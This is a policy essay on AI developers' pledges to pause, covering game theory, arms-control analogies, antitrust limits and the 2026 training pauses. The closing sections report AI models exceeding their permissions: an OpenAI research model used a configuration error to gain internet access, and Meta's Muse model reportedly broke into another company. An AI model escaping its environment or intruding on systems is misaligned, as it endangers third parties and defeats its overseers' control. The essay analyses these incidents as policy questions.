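Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, that each would require. Anthropic would pause both development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

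This was a much clearer promise than most companies have made, but it had gaps. Anthropic decided whether its own safeguards were adequate. Its most important promise, to pause training, was only implicit. In the original wording quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic also committed to updating the policy regularly, so it could change the pledge without breaking the policy.

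Anthropic removed the pledge on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its safety policy. It presented the new version as keeping what had worked while making its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). It said it dropped the pledge mainly because the industry had not reached the consensus about risks that it had hoped for, and because a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe, since "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that competition had increased and that effective regulation was lacking.

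Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pledge with recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for the company's safety work, and regular risk reports with provision for outside review. An appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors. Anthropic revised the policy only three times between the first version and version 3.0, but then four more times between April and July, so competitors have to keep checking what it currently promises.

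Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pledge are serious and follow from the game theory. If racing is the best response to a racing rival, a developer that promises to stop alone is promising to act against its own judgement. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. The pledge was most valuable to others as evidence that Anthropic would pause under competitive pressure, and Anthropic dropped it when that pressure grew.

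thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely considered this a broken commitment. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything, and asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not. If their view is common, other developers are paying part of the cost of Anthropic's decision, since their pledges are now less believable too. Anthropic had little reason to take that part of the cost into account.

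Any cost to Anthropic itself is harder to find. Its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and its record stock market listing are good evidence that customers and investors did not desert the company, but they can't rule out a smaller loss. If dropping the pledge had reduced sales by 2 per cent, revenue without that loss would have been about $17.1 billion, and nobody outside the company could have noticed the difference.

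Even that kind of evidence is missing for staff. It would have to show how many safety researchers left and how many candidates turned down job offers, before and after February, and how those changes compare with changes at other developers. Without such figures, the absence of a visible exodus is only weak evidence that Anthropic didn't lose people it wanted to keep or hire.

Anthropic changed its policy in the same week as its confrontation with the Pentagon, which makes any estimate less reliable. People who admired its stand against the government may have forgiven the change or barely noticed it, so a before-and-after comparison would mix the effects of the two events.

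Schultz's point about leaders also applies here. Anthropic had good reason to consider the likely reaction before it acted, and it might have kept the pledge if it had expected half its researchers to resign. The small penalty in this case therefore doesn't prove that the penalty for breaking any pledge would be small. It does suggest that a competitor should not expect a large penalty when a company openly announces a change before it has had to pause and gives reasons that its staff find plausible.

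### Promises made to governments

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public evidence to score 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

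A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of compliance, which is different from finding a breach. A company might protect its weights well and say nothing about how, for fear of helping thieves. But a competitor that can't tell secret compliance from a broken promise can't rely on the promise.

The commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were closer to a pledge of restraint. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework, set thresholds for risks it would consider intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Anthropic signed, so its removal of its own pause pledge is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text. It could answer that each company sets its own thresholds, and no official body is responsible for settling the question.

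In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a defined capability level at which the company would pause. Without one, a company has hardly made a pledge to pause that it could break. The study measured the quality of the documents, not whether companies followed them.

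Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how a company can dispute that it broke a pledge. Google made the model available in March 2025 and published a safety document for it about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had called the early version "experimental" and said it was honouring its commitments. The commitments don't specify whether an experimental model that the public can already use counts as released, so an outsider would have to decide.

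### The employee statement and the White House accord

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employee statement of July 2026, is a request to the government and contains no promise that anyone could break. The signatories don't say what they would do if their employers sped up. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they don't call for a pause either. They also disagree with each other. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

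A competitor therefore can't assume that the 1,386 signatories would resign over a broken pledge. A developer that resumes racing could also cite the statement as an excuse, since its own employees have signed a text saying that no company can easily slow down alone. The statement may still raise audience costs indirectly. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote that he had signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". An employee who knows that hundreds of colleagues share a worry risks less by objecting in public.

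Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They promised four layers of safety controls and audits, including an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (September 2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it has no legal force, so it depends entirely on audience costs.

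As Gan notes, the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. A company could double its pace of research without breaking it, so a rival cannot treat compliance as evidence of restraint. Gan accepts that audits could reduce danger by making companies put more effort into safety, but estimates that they would achieve much less than a common rule on pace. In Gan's high-risk scenario, requiring every laboratory to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent if the laboratories continued to race, and to 4 per cent if they also coordinated their pace.

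| Pledge | What would break it | Who could tell | Who would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 | Training on without adequate safeguards | Employees, but Anthropic judged what was adequate | Employees and critics |
| Employee statement, July 2026 | Nothing, because it is a request | | |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Failing to set up the agreed controls and audits | Auditors and company boards | Perhaps the president, but with no set penalty |
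| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November 2026 | Starting the run before January | Employees and METR's embedded evaluators | Employees, critics and perhaps investors |

### How vague wording lowers the cost

A developer will be penalised for breaking a pledge only if its audience agrees that the pledge was broken. Suppose again that breaking a pledge is worth 30 to a developer and that the chance of discovery is one half. If the pledge is so clear that everyone would recognise a breach, the penalty must exceed 60 to deter a breach. If the wording is vague enough that the developer has a three in four chance of explaining the breach away, the penalty must exceed 240.

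Companies, like governments in a crisis, have good reasons to be vague in their pledges. Nobody knows which capabilities will prove dangerous, and a rigid promise could force a company to stop harmless work or let it continue work whose dangers nobody had foreseen. But a developer that is vague for honest reasons uses the same language as one that expects to break its word, so competitors can't tell them apart.

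Anthropic's delay until January is easier to judge than its earlier pledge because it has a date, and because whether a large training run has started is closer to a matter of fact than whether safeguards are adequate. Anthropic could remove most of the remaining doubt about what counts as pretraining by publishing a limit on the computing power any single run may use before January. An early start would then be much harder to explain away.

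## Restraint that depends on what rivals do next

Anthropic has said that its pretraining delay could last beyond January if its own safeguards aren't ready. It could also have used conditional restraint, making the length of the delay depend on what its competitors did. In conditional restraint, a developer takes a first step alone, says what response would lead it to go further, and returns to its normal pace if no response comes. For example, a company might stop large training runs for two months and promise to wait another four if two named competitors stop theirs.

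It is much easier for a company to promise to slow down if its rivals do than to slow down first. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause. He replied, "I think so," but added that the coordination would be hard, according to the exchange reproduced in Shapira's *Special Report*. If every company promised only to follow, none would ever slow down, even if every promise were sincere.

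### Why repetition can change the outcome

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where a disaster lowers each developer's payoff by 250, each gets 37.5 if both hold back and nothing if both race. If only one races, it gets 42.5 and the other loses 17.5. Racing is better by 5 against a restrained rival and by 17.5 against a racing one, so a developer that chooses only once should race.

Suppose instead that the two developers face this choice every quarter and can see what the other did last time. Each multiplies the next quarter's payoff by a weight, w, which is lower if the developer is impatient or thinks the race may soon be over. Each holds back until the other races, and then races for good. A developer that races first gets 42.5 once and nothing afterwards, while one that keeps holding back gets 37.5 every quarter, worth 37.5/(1 − w) in total. Holding back is better if w is at least 0.12.

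The figure is this low only because the response to cheating is quick. If cheating goes unnoticed for k quarters, the condition becomes wᵏ ≥ 0.12, so w must be at least 0.34 for a two-quarter delay and 0.59 for a one-year delay.

The race also has to last long enough for a response to matter. If AI that builds its own successors made it 90 per cent likely that the contest would end by the next quarter, w could be no higher than 0.1, and both developers would race. They would also race if everyone could foresee which round would be the last. Nobody can punish cheating in that round, so both will race in it whatever happened before. Restraint in the second-to-last round therefore brings no reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

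Repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because racing is still the best response to a rival that always races. But in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), the economist Pedro Dal Bó found that participants cooperated much more often in a prisoner's dilemma that might continue for more rounds than in one they played once.

The rival has a reason to hold back because the developer threatens to end its pause. If the developer were never going to end its pause, the rival would get 42.5 a quarter by racing and only 37.5 by holding back. An unconditional pause in a prisoner's dilemma therefore rewards the rival for racing.

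Making restraint conditional also limits what the developer can lose. If both are racing, the developer loses 17.5 by holding back for a single quarter. If the rival then responds and both hold back from then on, the developer gains 37.5 a quarter. When w is 0.9, that future gain is worth 337.5, so the first step is worthwhile if the chance of a response is above about 5 per cent. When w is 0.5, the chance must be at least 47 per cent. If the developer paused unconditionally and the rival never responded, it would lose 175 when w is 0.9, ten times as much as in the single quarter.

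These calculations assume that the prize and the danger recur every quarter. That assumption fits competition to sell successive models better than it fits a contest for one decisive breakthrough.

### How large the first step should be

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for the United States to begin such a process with the Soviet Union. He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. A government would say that it wanted to reduce tension, then take a series of small steps on dates announced in advance. It would invite the other side to respond with a step of its own choosing, but would continue for some time even without a response.

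Every step had to be clear and easy to check, and none could weaken the government's ability to retaliate. If the other side responded in kind, later steps could be bolder. If it tried to take advantage, the government would firmly resist that move. Osgood expected a suspicious opponent to dismiss a single gesture as a trick, but hoped that a long series of gestures would be harder to dismiss.

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd studied the size of the first step toward cooperation. In his model, two states choose twice whether to cooperate, with lower stakes the first time. A trustworthy state prefers to cooperate if the other does, as in an assurance game, while an untrustworthy one would rather exploit a cooperative partner. Neither state knows which kind the other is.

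A small first concession proves little in this model, because an untrustworthy state would make it too, to exploit the other's trust when the stakes rise. A very large concession would be convincing, but a trustworthy state won't risk one if an untrustworthy partner could take advantage of it and do too much damage. The first concession therefore has to be large enough to deter untrustworthy states from imitating it, but small enough that a trustworthy state could survive being exploited.

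The original two-company illustration, with a loss of 400, shows both limits. Suppose both developers are racing and one pauses partially, by an amount x, where 0 is no pause and 1 is full restraint. It thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival will respond with full restraint. A sincere developer would gain 60 from that response and loses 10x by pausing, so it will accept a pause of up to 0.6. A pretender that gives no weight to disaster would gain 30 by racing against the restrained rival but loses 30x by reducing its own chances of winning, so it will accept a pause of up to only 0.1. A pause between 0.1 and 0.6 is therefore convincing, and if the rival ignores it, the sincere developer loses at most 6.

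Kydd's reasoning gives grounds to doubt that Osgood's smallest steps would convince a rival, as does Quek's finding that most low-cost signals didn't make a threat more credible. But small steps can add up to a large sacrifice if a government keeps taking them while its rival does nothing in return, and a government that was only pretending would have to make the same sacrifice.

### Three first steps between nuclear powers

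| First step | What the other side did | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet halt to nuclear tests, August 1985 | The United States kept testing | The Soviet Union resumed in February 1987 |
| US withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons, September 1991 | The Soviet Union announced similar cuts eight days later | Both sides withdrew thousands of warheads, without inspections |
| US renunciation of biological weapons, November 1969 | The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them and secretly expanded its programme | Russia's president admitted this in 1992 |

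The Soviet moratorium is the closest of the three to the conditional pause an AI company might try. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He said the halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. The Reagan administration refused, saying that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests, a ban would be hard to verify, and the United States needed to test its own weapons.

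A rival might ignore an AI developer's pause for much the same reasons as these objections. A state that has just completed its tests gives up little by stopping, so American officials had reason to doubt that the halt was much of a sacrifice. They also wanted to conduct their own tests regardless of what the Soviet Union did, so they might have gone ahead even if they had fully believed in the moratorium.

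Gorbachev also weakened his own condition by extending the moratorium several times while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. The Americans benefited from the Soviet halt without stopping their own tests. Osgood would have approved of some persistence, but after a year the threat to resume can't have worried Washington much. The Soviet Union tested again on 26 February 1987, three weeks after the first American test of that year.

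The moratorium had more effect on Americans outside the administration. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let American seismologists, working with an environmental group, install instruments near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. That weakened the argument that nobody could verify a ban. That August the House of Representatives voted for a one-year halt to all but the smallest tests, but the measure didn't become law, and the United States went on testing until 1992. An AI developer whose pause fails to move its competitors might likewise influence legislators.

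President George H. W. Bush had much more success in 1991. On 27 September, he announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He called on the Soviet Union to take similar steps. Gorbachev did so on 5 October and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests.

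Circumstances did a lot to speed up this exchange. A failed coup in Moscow that August had left both governments worried about who would control thousands of small, portable Soviet warheads. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, had dissolved in July, so many of the American weapons had little purpose left. In terms of the earlier models, restraint was already close to being each side's best choice, and Gorbachev learned from Bush's announcement that he could choose it. The lack of inspections caused trouble later, when American officials questioned whether Russia had kept all of its promises.

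The response to Richard Nixon's decision on biological weapons was the most misleading. On 25 November 1969 he announced that the United States would give up these weapons and destroy its stocks, without asking for anything in return. His advisers thought the weapons had little military value for a country with a nuclear arsenal. In 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, and in 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention. An observer at the time would have seen a model case of leading by example.

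The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, while the United States largely trusted the false Soviet renunciation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The American renunciation was real, but according to Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), people in the Soviet programme believed that the United States was hiding a programme of its own.

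Making the renunciation conditional would have changed little, because the treaty provided for no inspections and the United States could not prove a breach for many years. An AI developer that extends its pause because a competitor says it has paused too would be in the same position, unless someone can verify that claim.

### The dispute over stopping alone

In November 2026 several well-known writers on AI argued about whether a company should stop without waiting for its rivals. The blogger Scott Alexander had started the argument with an essay called *Against SURA*, which stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". In a definition quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Alexander applies the term to people who think that companies, employees and countries that take the danger seriously must stop, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

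Alexander divides strategies into Plan A, which works towards a global pause, and Plan C, which covers everything else. He prefers Plan A but thinks it will probably fail. In that case, he expects survival to depend largely on whether the leading companies take alignment seriously and have time to work on it. If the most careful companies stop and their most worried employees resign, less careful people will be in charge when it matters. He therefore thinks that supporters of a global pause should avoid actions that would ruin Plan C.

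This is consistent with what he has written before. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary supporter of a pause keeps proposing a transparent and enforceable agreement with China, while an opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause that nobody has suggested. The supporter agrees that a unilateral pause wouldn't work.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. Irving defends a limited or conditional pause, in which a company resumes training if other companies don't follow. The company would stop all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability research as well. Its staff would move to alignment research and existing products instead of losing their jobs.

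Irving also sees an advantage in going first. A company that pauses alone can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. It can then work with other companies and governments to adapt the definition and make it stricter. Osgood similarly let the other side choose its own response, because two sides with different weapons could argue for years about what counts as an equal cut.

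thezvi agrees that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that a large share of the chances of success therefore lies in Plan C. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. Supporting a global pause while preparing for its failure also seems right to him for the world as a whole, though not necessarily for each person or group. He expects reasonable forms of stopping and speaking out to help even Plan C, though he is unsure. He also rejects the argument that a company may build something that might kill everyone because another company would otherwise do it.

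Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to Plan C itself in *Contra Scott on SURA*. In his description, the careful companies widen their lead as much as they can, pause together when AI is about to become really dangerous, and release an aligned system just before the others catch up. He argues that this is effectively the same as the openly nationalist plan, because in both cases a group that considers itself good races to get ahead of everyone else. He thinks people should instead act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, a principle he says he learned partly from Alexander.

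Buterin's objection is moral, but it also has a strategic side. A company outside the chosen group would see competitors racing for a decisive lead and promising to be careful once they had it. Patell and Guest's model suggests that this company would be hard to reassure. It would have strong reason to hurry, and hurrying would shorten the pause that Plan C depends on.

In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander said his first choice is still a mutual pause that includes governments. His second is for the most safety-minded companies to agree on a pause among themselves, and he accepts the risk that they will fail to agree.

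After that reply, Alexander and Irving disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. A conditional pause includes a plan for what happens if the race continues, so it falls outside Alexander's definition of SURA. For careful companies to pause together, one of them also has to propose it, and the others may take the proposal more seriously if that company has already stopped. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much harm a first step does if nobody follows, and how badly a careful company will need the lead it gives up.

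A six-week pause would use up about a quarter of a company's six-month lead, or nearly half of a three-month lead. People disagree about how much that matters. As thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place. But a company that expects to need its lead later for months of alignment work has more to lose from a pause than one that mainly hopes others will copy its practices.

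Chinese developers may be less able to exploit a pause than people often assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies advanced more slowly, Chinese ones would have less to learn from. The article concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and that longer delays before release would probably preserve the lead. These estimates are for a slowdown by American companies in general. If only Anthropic paused, Chinese developers could still learn from OpenAI and Google.

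### Acting on ambiguous evidence

Irving disputes the idea that a conditional pause should be easier for a company to accept than an unconditional one because the company can stop pausing if it doesn't work. He argues that a company can carry out an unconditional pause using facts about itself, whereas a conditional pause requires it to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about how its rivals are responding, which companies tend not to do.

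Two months into the pause, the company might find that one competitor has postponed a release, another has moved some researchers to safety work, and a third has said that it shares the company's concerns. The postponed model may just be late, and the researchers may have moved for reasons unrelated to the pause. Even if all three have slowed down, the company has to guess whether they would stay slow if it kept pausing, while it knows exactly how many customers it has lost.

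The risk of a mistake would also grow over time. Suppose two developers are both honestly pausing, and each has a 10 per cent chance every month of wrongly concluding that the other has resumed. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 72 per cent chance that at least one of them makes this mistake within six months. If a single mistake sends both back to racing for good, the pause is more likely than not to fail within six months, even though neither has cheated.

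Game theorists have studied conditional restraint in a strategy called tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). But if two players both use it and one misreads a single move, they can keep punishing each other in turn. Later researchers found that a player who sometimes overlooks an apparent breach does better when mistakes are common. However, a rival that knows a developer will overlook some breaches has more reason to risk one.

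In the repeated game with a weight of 0.9, a developer that waits one more quarter for a rival that is in fact racing loses 17.5, while one that wrongly ends a lasting mutual pause loses hundreds. The developer should therefore wait even if it thinks the rival is probably racing. A board would find this hard to accept, because the 17.5 would appear in the next quarter's results and the larger loss is a forecast.

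A company could reduce the need for judgement by deciding in advance what counts as a response. It might say that its pause will end on 1 March unless two named competitors have let an embedded evaluator confirm that they have started no training run above a stated size. The company would then have to establish a fact rather than argue about motives, and competitors that wanted the pause to continue would have to open their records. If the pause instead lasted until an evaluator found a breach, a competitor could prolong it by refusing access.

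### Clauses that let a company lower its safeguards

Some companies' safety policies contain the opposite condition. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said its safeguards would remain more protective than the competitor's.

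Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar provision. If another developer passed a dangerous level of capability without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that this would add little to the existing danger. It would then acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. The policy came more than a year before Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause.

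Rodriguez treats OpenAI's clause as evidence that no company wants to slow down first. The clause could also deter rivals from racing. In the original illustration, a rival gets 20 by racing against a restrained developer, but −30 if the developer races in response. Even a rival that gives no weight to disaster loses its reason to race, because its chance of winning falls from 0.8 back to 0.5, the same as if both had held back.

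The deterrent is weak as written, however, because OpenAI says only that it "may" respond and decides for itself whether the condition has been met. A rival can't tell whether a careless release would lead to retaliation. It may also doubt that slightly weaker safeguards at OpenAI would hurt it much, since most of the harm from a misused model falls on other people.

These clauses also offer a rival nothing in return for adopting stricter safeguards, while one that cuts corners can expect OpenAI's requirements to fall. A company that wanted to encourage restraint could also promise to match it, for example by holding back its most capable hacking model for another month if two competitors did the same.

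The risk also grows with the number of companies. If each of five companies has a 5 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 23 per cent. If that release allows all the others to lower their standards, the least careful company has great influence over the rest. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor would limit how far its own standards fell, if it kept the promise.

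### Agreements with penalties

A group of developers could avoid some of these problems by accepting a penalty for breaking their word. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira extended Han's earlier model of careful and careless developers. They first looked at punishing every developer that takes risks. This reduces danger when carelessness is harmful, but suppresses fast development when the risk is small and society would benefit from the speed.

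Han and colleagues then let developers choose whether to make a binding agreement to act safely, with penalties only for those that sign and break it. Other developers or an institution can impose the penalties. They found that this produced socially beneficial outcomes across the short races they studied, because developers remained free to move fast where an agreement wasn't worth making.

The penalty need not be very large. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a developer gains only 5 by racing while its partner holds back, so any penalty above 5, if it were certain to be imposed, would make the developer keep an agreement that its partner was keeping. The penalty would have to exceed 17.5 to make the developer hold back even when its partner had broken the agreement. Somebody also has to detect the breach, which has been the hardest part in practice.

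*Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI, proposes that developers or outsiders test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain kinds of research and development, and the other developers pause related work once they are told. Researchers then study the capability and work out what precautions it requires. Each developer resumes only when it has met an agreed safety threshold.

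Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with each other, hire the same auditor to run the tests, or follow a law that required them to test and pause. A shared auditor might be especially useful for the problem Irving raises, because it could check whether each company had paused and tell the others.

A failed test is easier to interpret than a rival's behaviour, so the scheme removes much of the guesswork about when to pause. But it gives companies a reason not to look hard for dangerous capabilities, since finding one stops their work. Competitors would also learn something about how advanced the leader's model is, which Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest could make some races more dangerous. And a company far behind may resent having to stop because of a model it doesn't have.

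### Where antitrust law draws the line

Companies that agree to produce less usually have a legal problem. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* raises the question of whether American antitrust law might prevent a joint slowdown. The most relevant provision is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that decides on its own to pause has made no agreement, so section 1 doesn't apply to it.

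| What companies do | General position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| One company pauses and announces it | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Others watch and separately decide to slow down | Lawful on its own, but signs of private contact could suggest an agreement |
| One company publicly offers to hold back if a named rival does | Uncertain, because regulators may see an invitation to collude |
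| Companies promise each other to delay training or releases | Risky, even if safety is the motive |
| Companies jointly ask for a law that slows everyone | Lawful, because courts protect petitions to the government |

Conditional restraint falls in the most uncertain part of this table. In 2004 the head of Valassis, an American publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, told analysts on a public call that his company would stop undercutting its only major rival, but would return to the price war if the rival didn't reciprocate. The Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2006 that this was an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled. Like a conditional pause, its offer included a first step, a requested response and a threat to resume.

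An AI developer could argue that it was trying to prevent a catastrophe, not raise prices. That might persuade officials not to bring a case, but it would be an uncertain defence in court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law doesn't let competitors restrict competition on the ground that competition itself is dangerous.

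Companies have more freedom to develop common safety standards, since courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against its effects on competition. An agreement on how to test models is therefore easier to defend than an agreement on when to release them. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, though its answer doesn't prevent private parties from suing.

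The contract between developers has the most obvious antitrust risk of Alaga and Schuett's four versions. A shared auditor carries less risk if each company hires it separately and decides for itself how to act on the results, but then no company can rely on the others to pause. A law that requires the pause largely removes the antitrust risk, because companies that obey it don't need to promise each other anything.

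## How competitors responded to restraint in 2026

In early June 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly offering to slow its own training. Anthropic wrote that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, and that the company would help build what a credible slowdown would need (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had written that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately decide the rules. By the end of November, both companies had held back training, and OpenAI had shelved a new model.

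| Step | What the company held back | Stated reason | What outsiders could check at the time | What rivals did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its Astra model might reach critical hacking ability | Almost nothing | Anthropic revealed a pause of its own about two weeks later |
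| Anthropic, revealed around 1 September | Several weeks of training on some unreleased models | Two incidents that came to light in late July | Nothing, because Anthropic had not announced it | OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a new incident |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet | Little | Anthropic delayed a training run in November, for a different stated reason |
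| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's unauthorised behaviour | That the model didn't appear | Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Its next pretraining run, by at least six weeks | A higher standard of safety, with no incident behind it | METR's team was on site | OpenAI published an essay the same day, with no new delay |

The last column gives only the order of events. It is much harder to tell whether any of these steps caused the next one.

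### Pauses that followed accidents

OpenAI had already restarted some of the paused work when it announced its first slowdown on 18 August, according to Liu (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. Anthropic's pause followed its own incidents in late July and lasted several weeks, so the two pauses probably overlapped. For part of August, both companies may have had work paused without having told the public. Neither pause can have influenced the other unless staff gossiped about them.

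Nolan described Anthropic as the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause. OpenAI's example may have made Anthropic more willing to disclose its pause, even if it had no effect on what Anthropic did. A company that fears looking weak to investors risks less by disclosing a pause after a rival has done so.

These pauses followed accidents, so they are weak evidence of what either company prefers. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that let them execute code or use tools with internet access, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A developer that cared only about profit would probably have done much the same, because another attack could bring lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. Competitors could learn more from restraint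 that went beyond the immediate repairs, such as OpenAI's decision to keep its largest planned run on hold after other training restarted.

Not every company visibly slowed after an accident. Meta's Muse model also broke into another company, on 5 August according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Two weeks later, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with an acceleration at Meta. If that contrast was fair, an accident doesn't force a company to stop training, and OpenAI's pause is slightly better evidence of its priorities than it first appears. But two weeks is a short time to judge Meta's response.

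OpenAI said its new security standards had caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. It estimated that closer monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the model use being monitored. Customers would have noticed little of this at first. According to Liu, Altman said that OpenAI still expected to launch new models soon and that the pause would affect later releases.

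The pause came at a bad time for OpenAI's business. OpenAI's growth had disappointed some investors, and its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic. A delay does more harm to a company that is behind, which ought to make the pause more convincing. But Liu also found people online who suspected marketing, or who wondered whether "safety" would become the standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders had no good way to tell which explanation was true.

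In August, Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. OpenAI had become more willing to go first than it was in June. This did not exactly contradict its earlier position, since a company can slow its own work and still want governments to make the rules. The attack on Hugging Face came between Altman's June and August statements and is a more likely cause of the change than anything Anthropic wrote in June.

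In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

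OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. Training had restarted 22 days earlier, a delay twice as long as the pause itself. If Google had slowed down in October to match OpenAI, it would have been matching a company that had already resumed training.

OpenAI later said that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). If the leading American companies are about three months apart, the 11-day pause was roughly an eighth of that gap. Choosing to pause may have delayed OpenAI by less than 11 days, because its engineers spent part of that time on repairs that the accident had made unavoidable.

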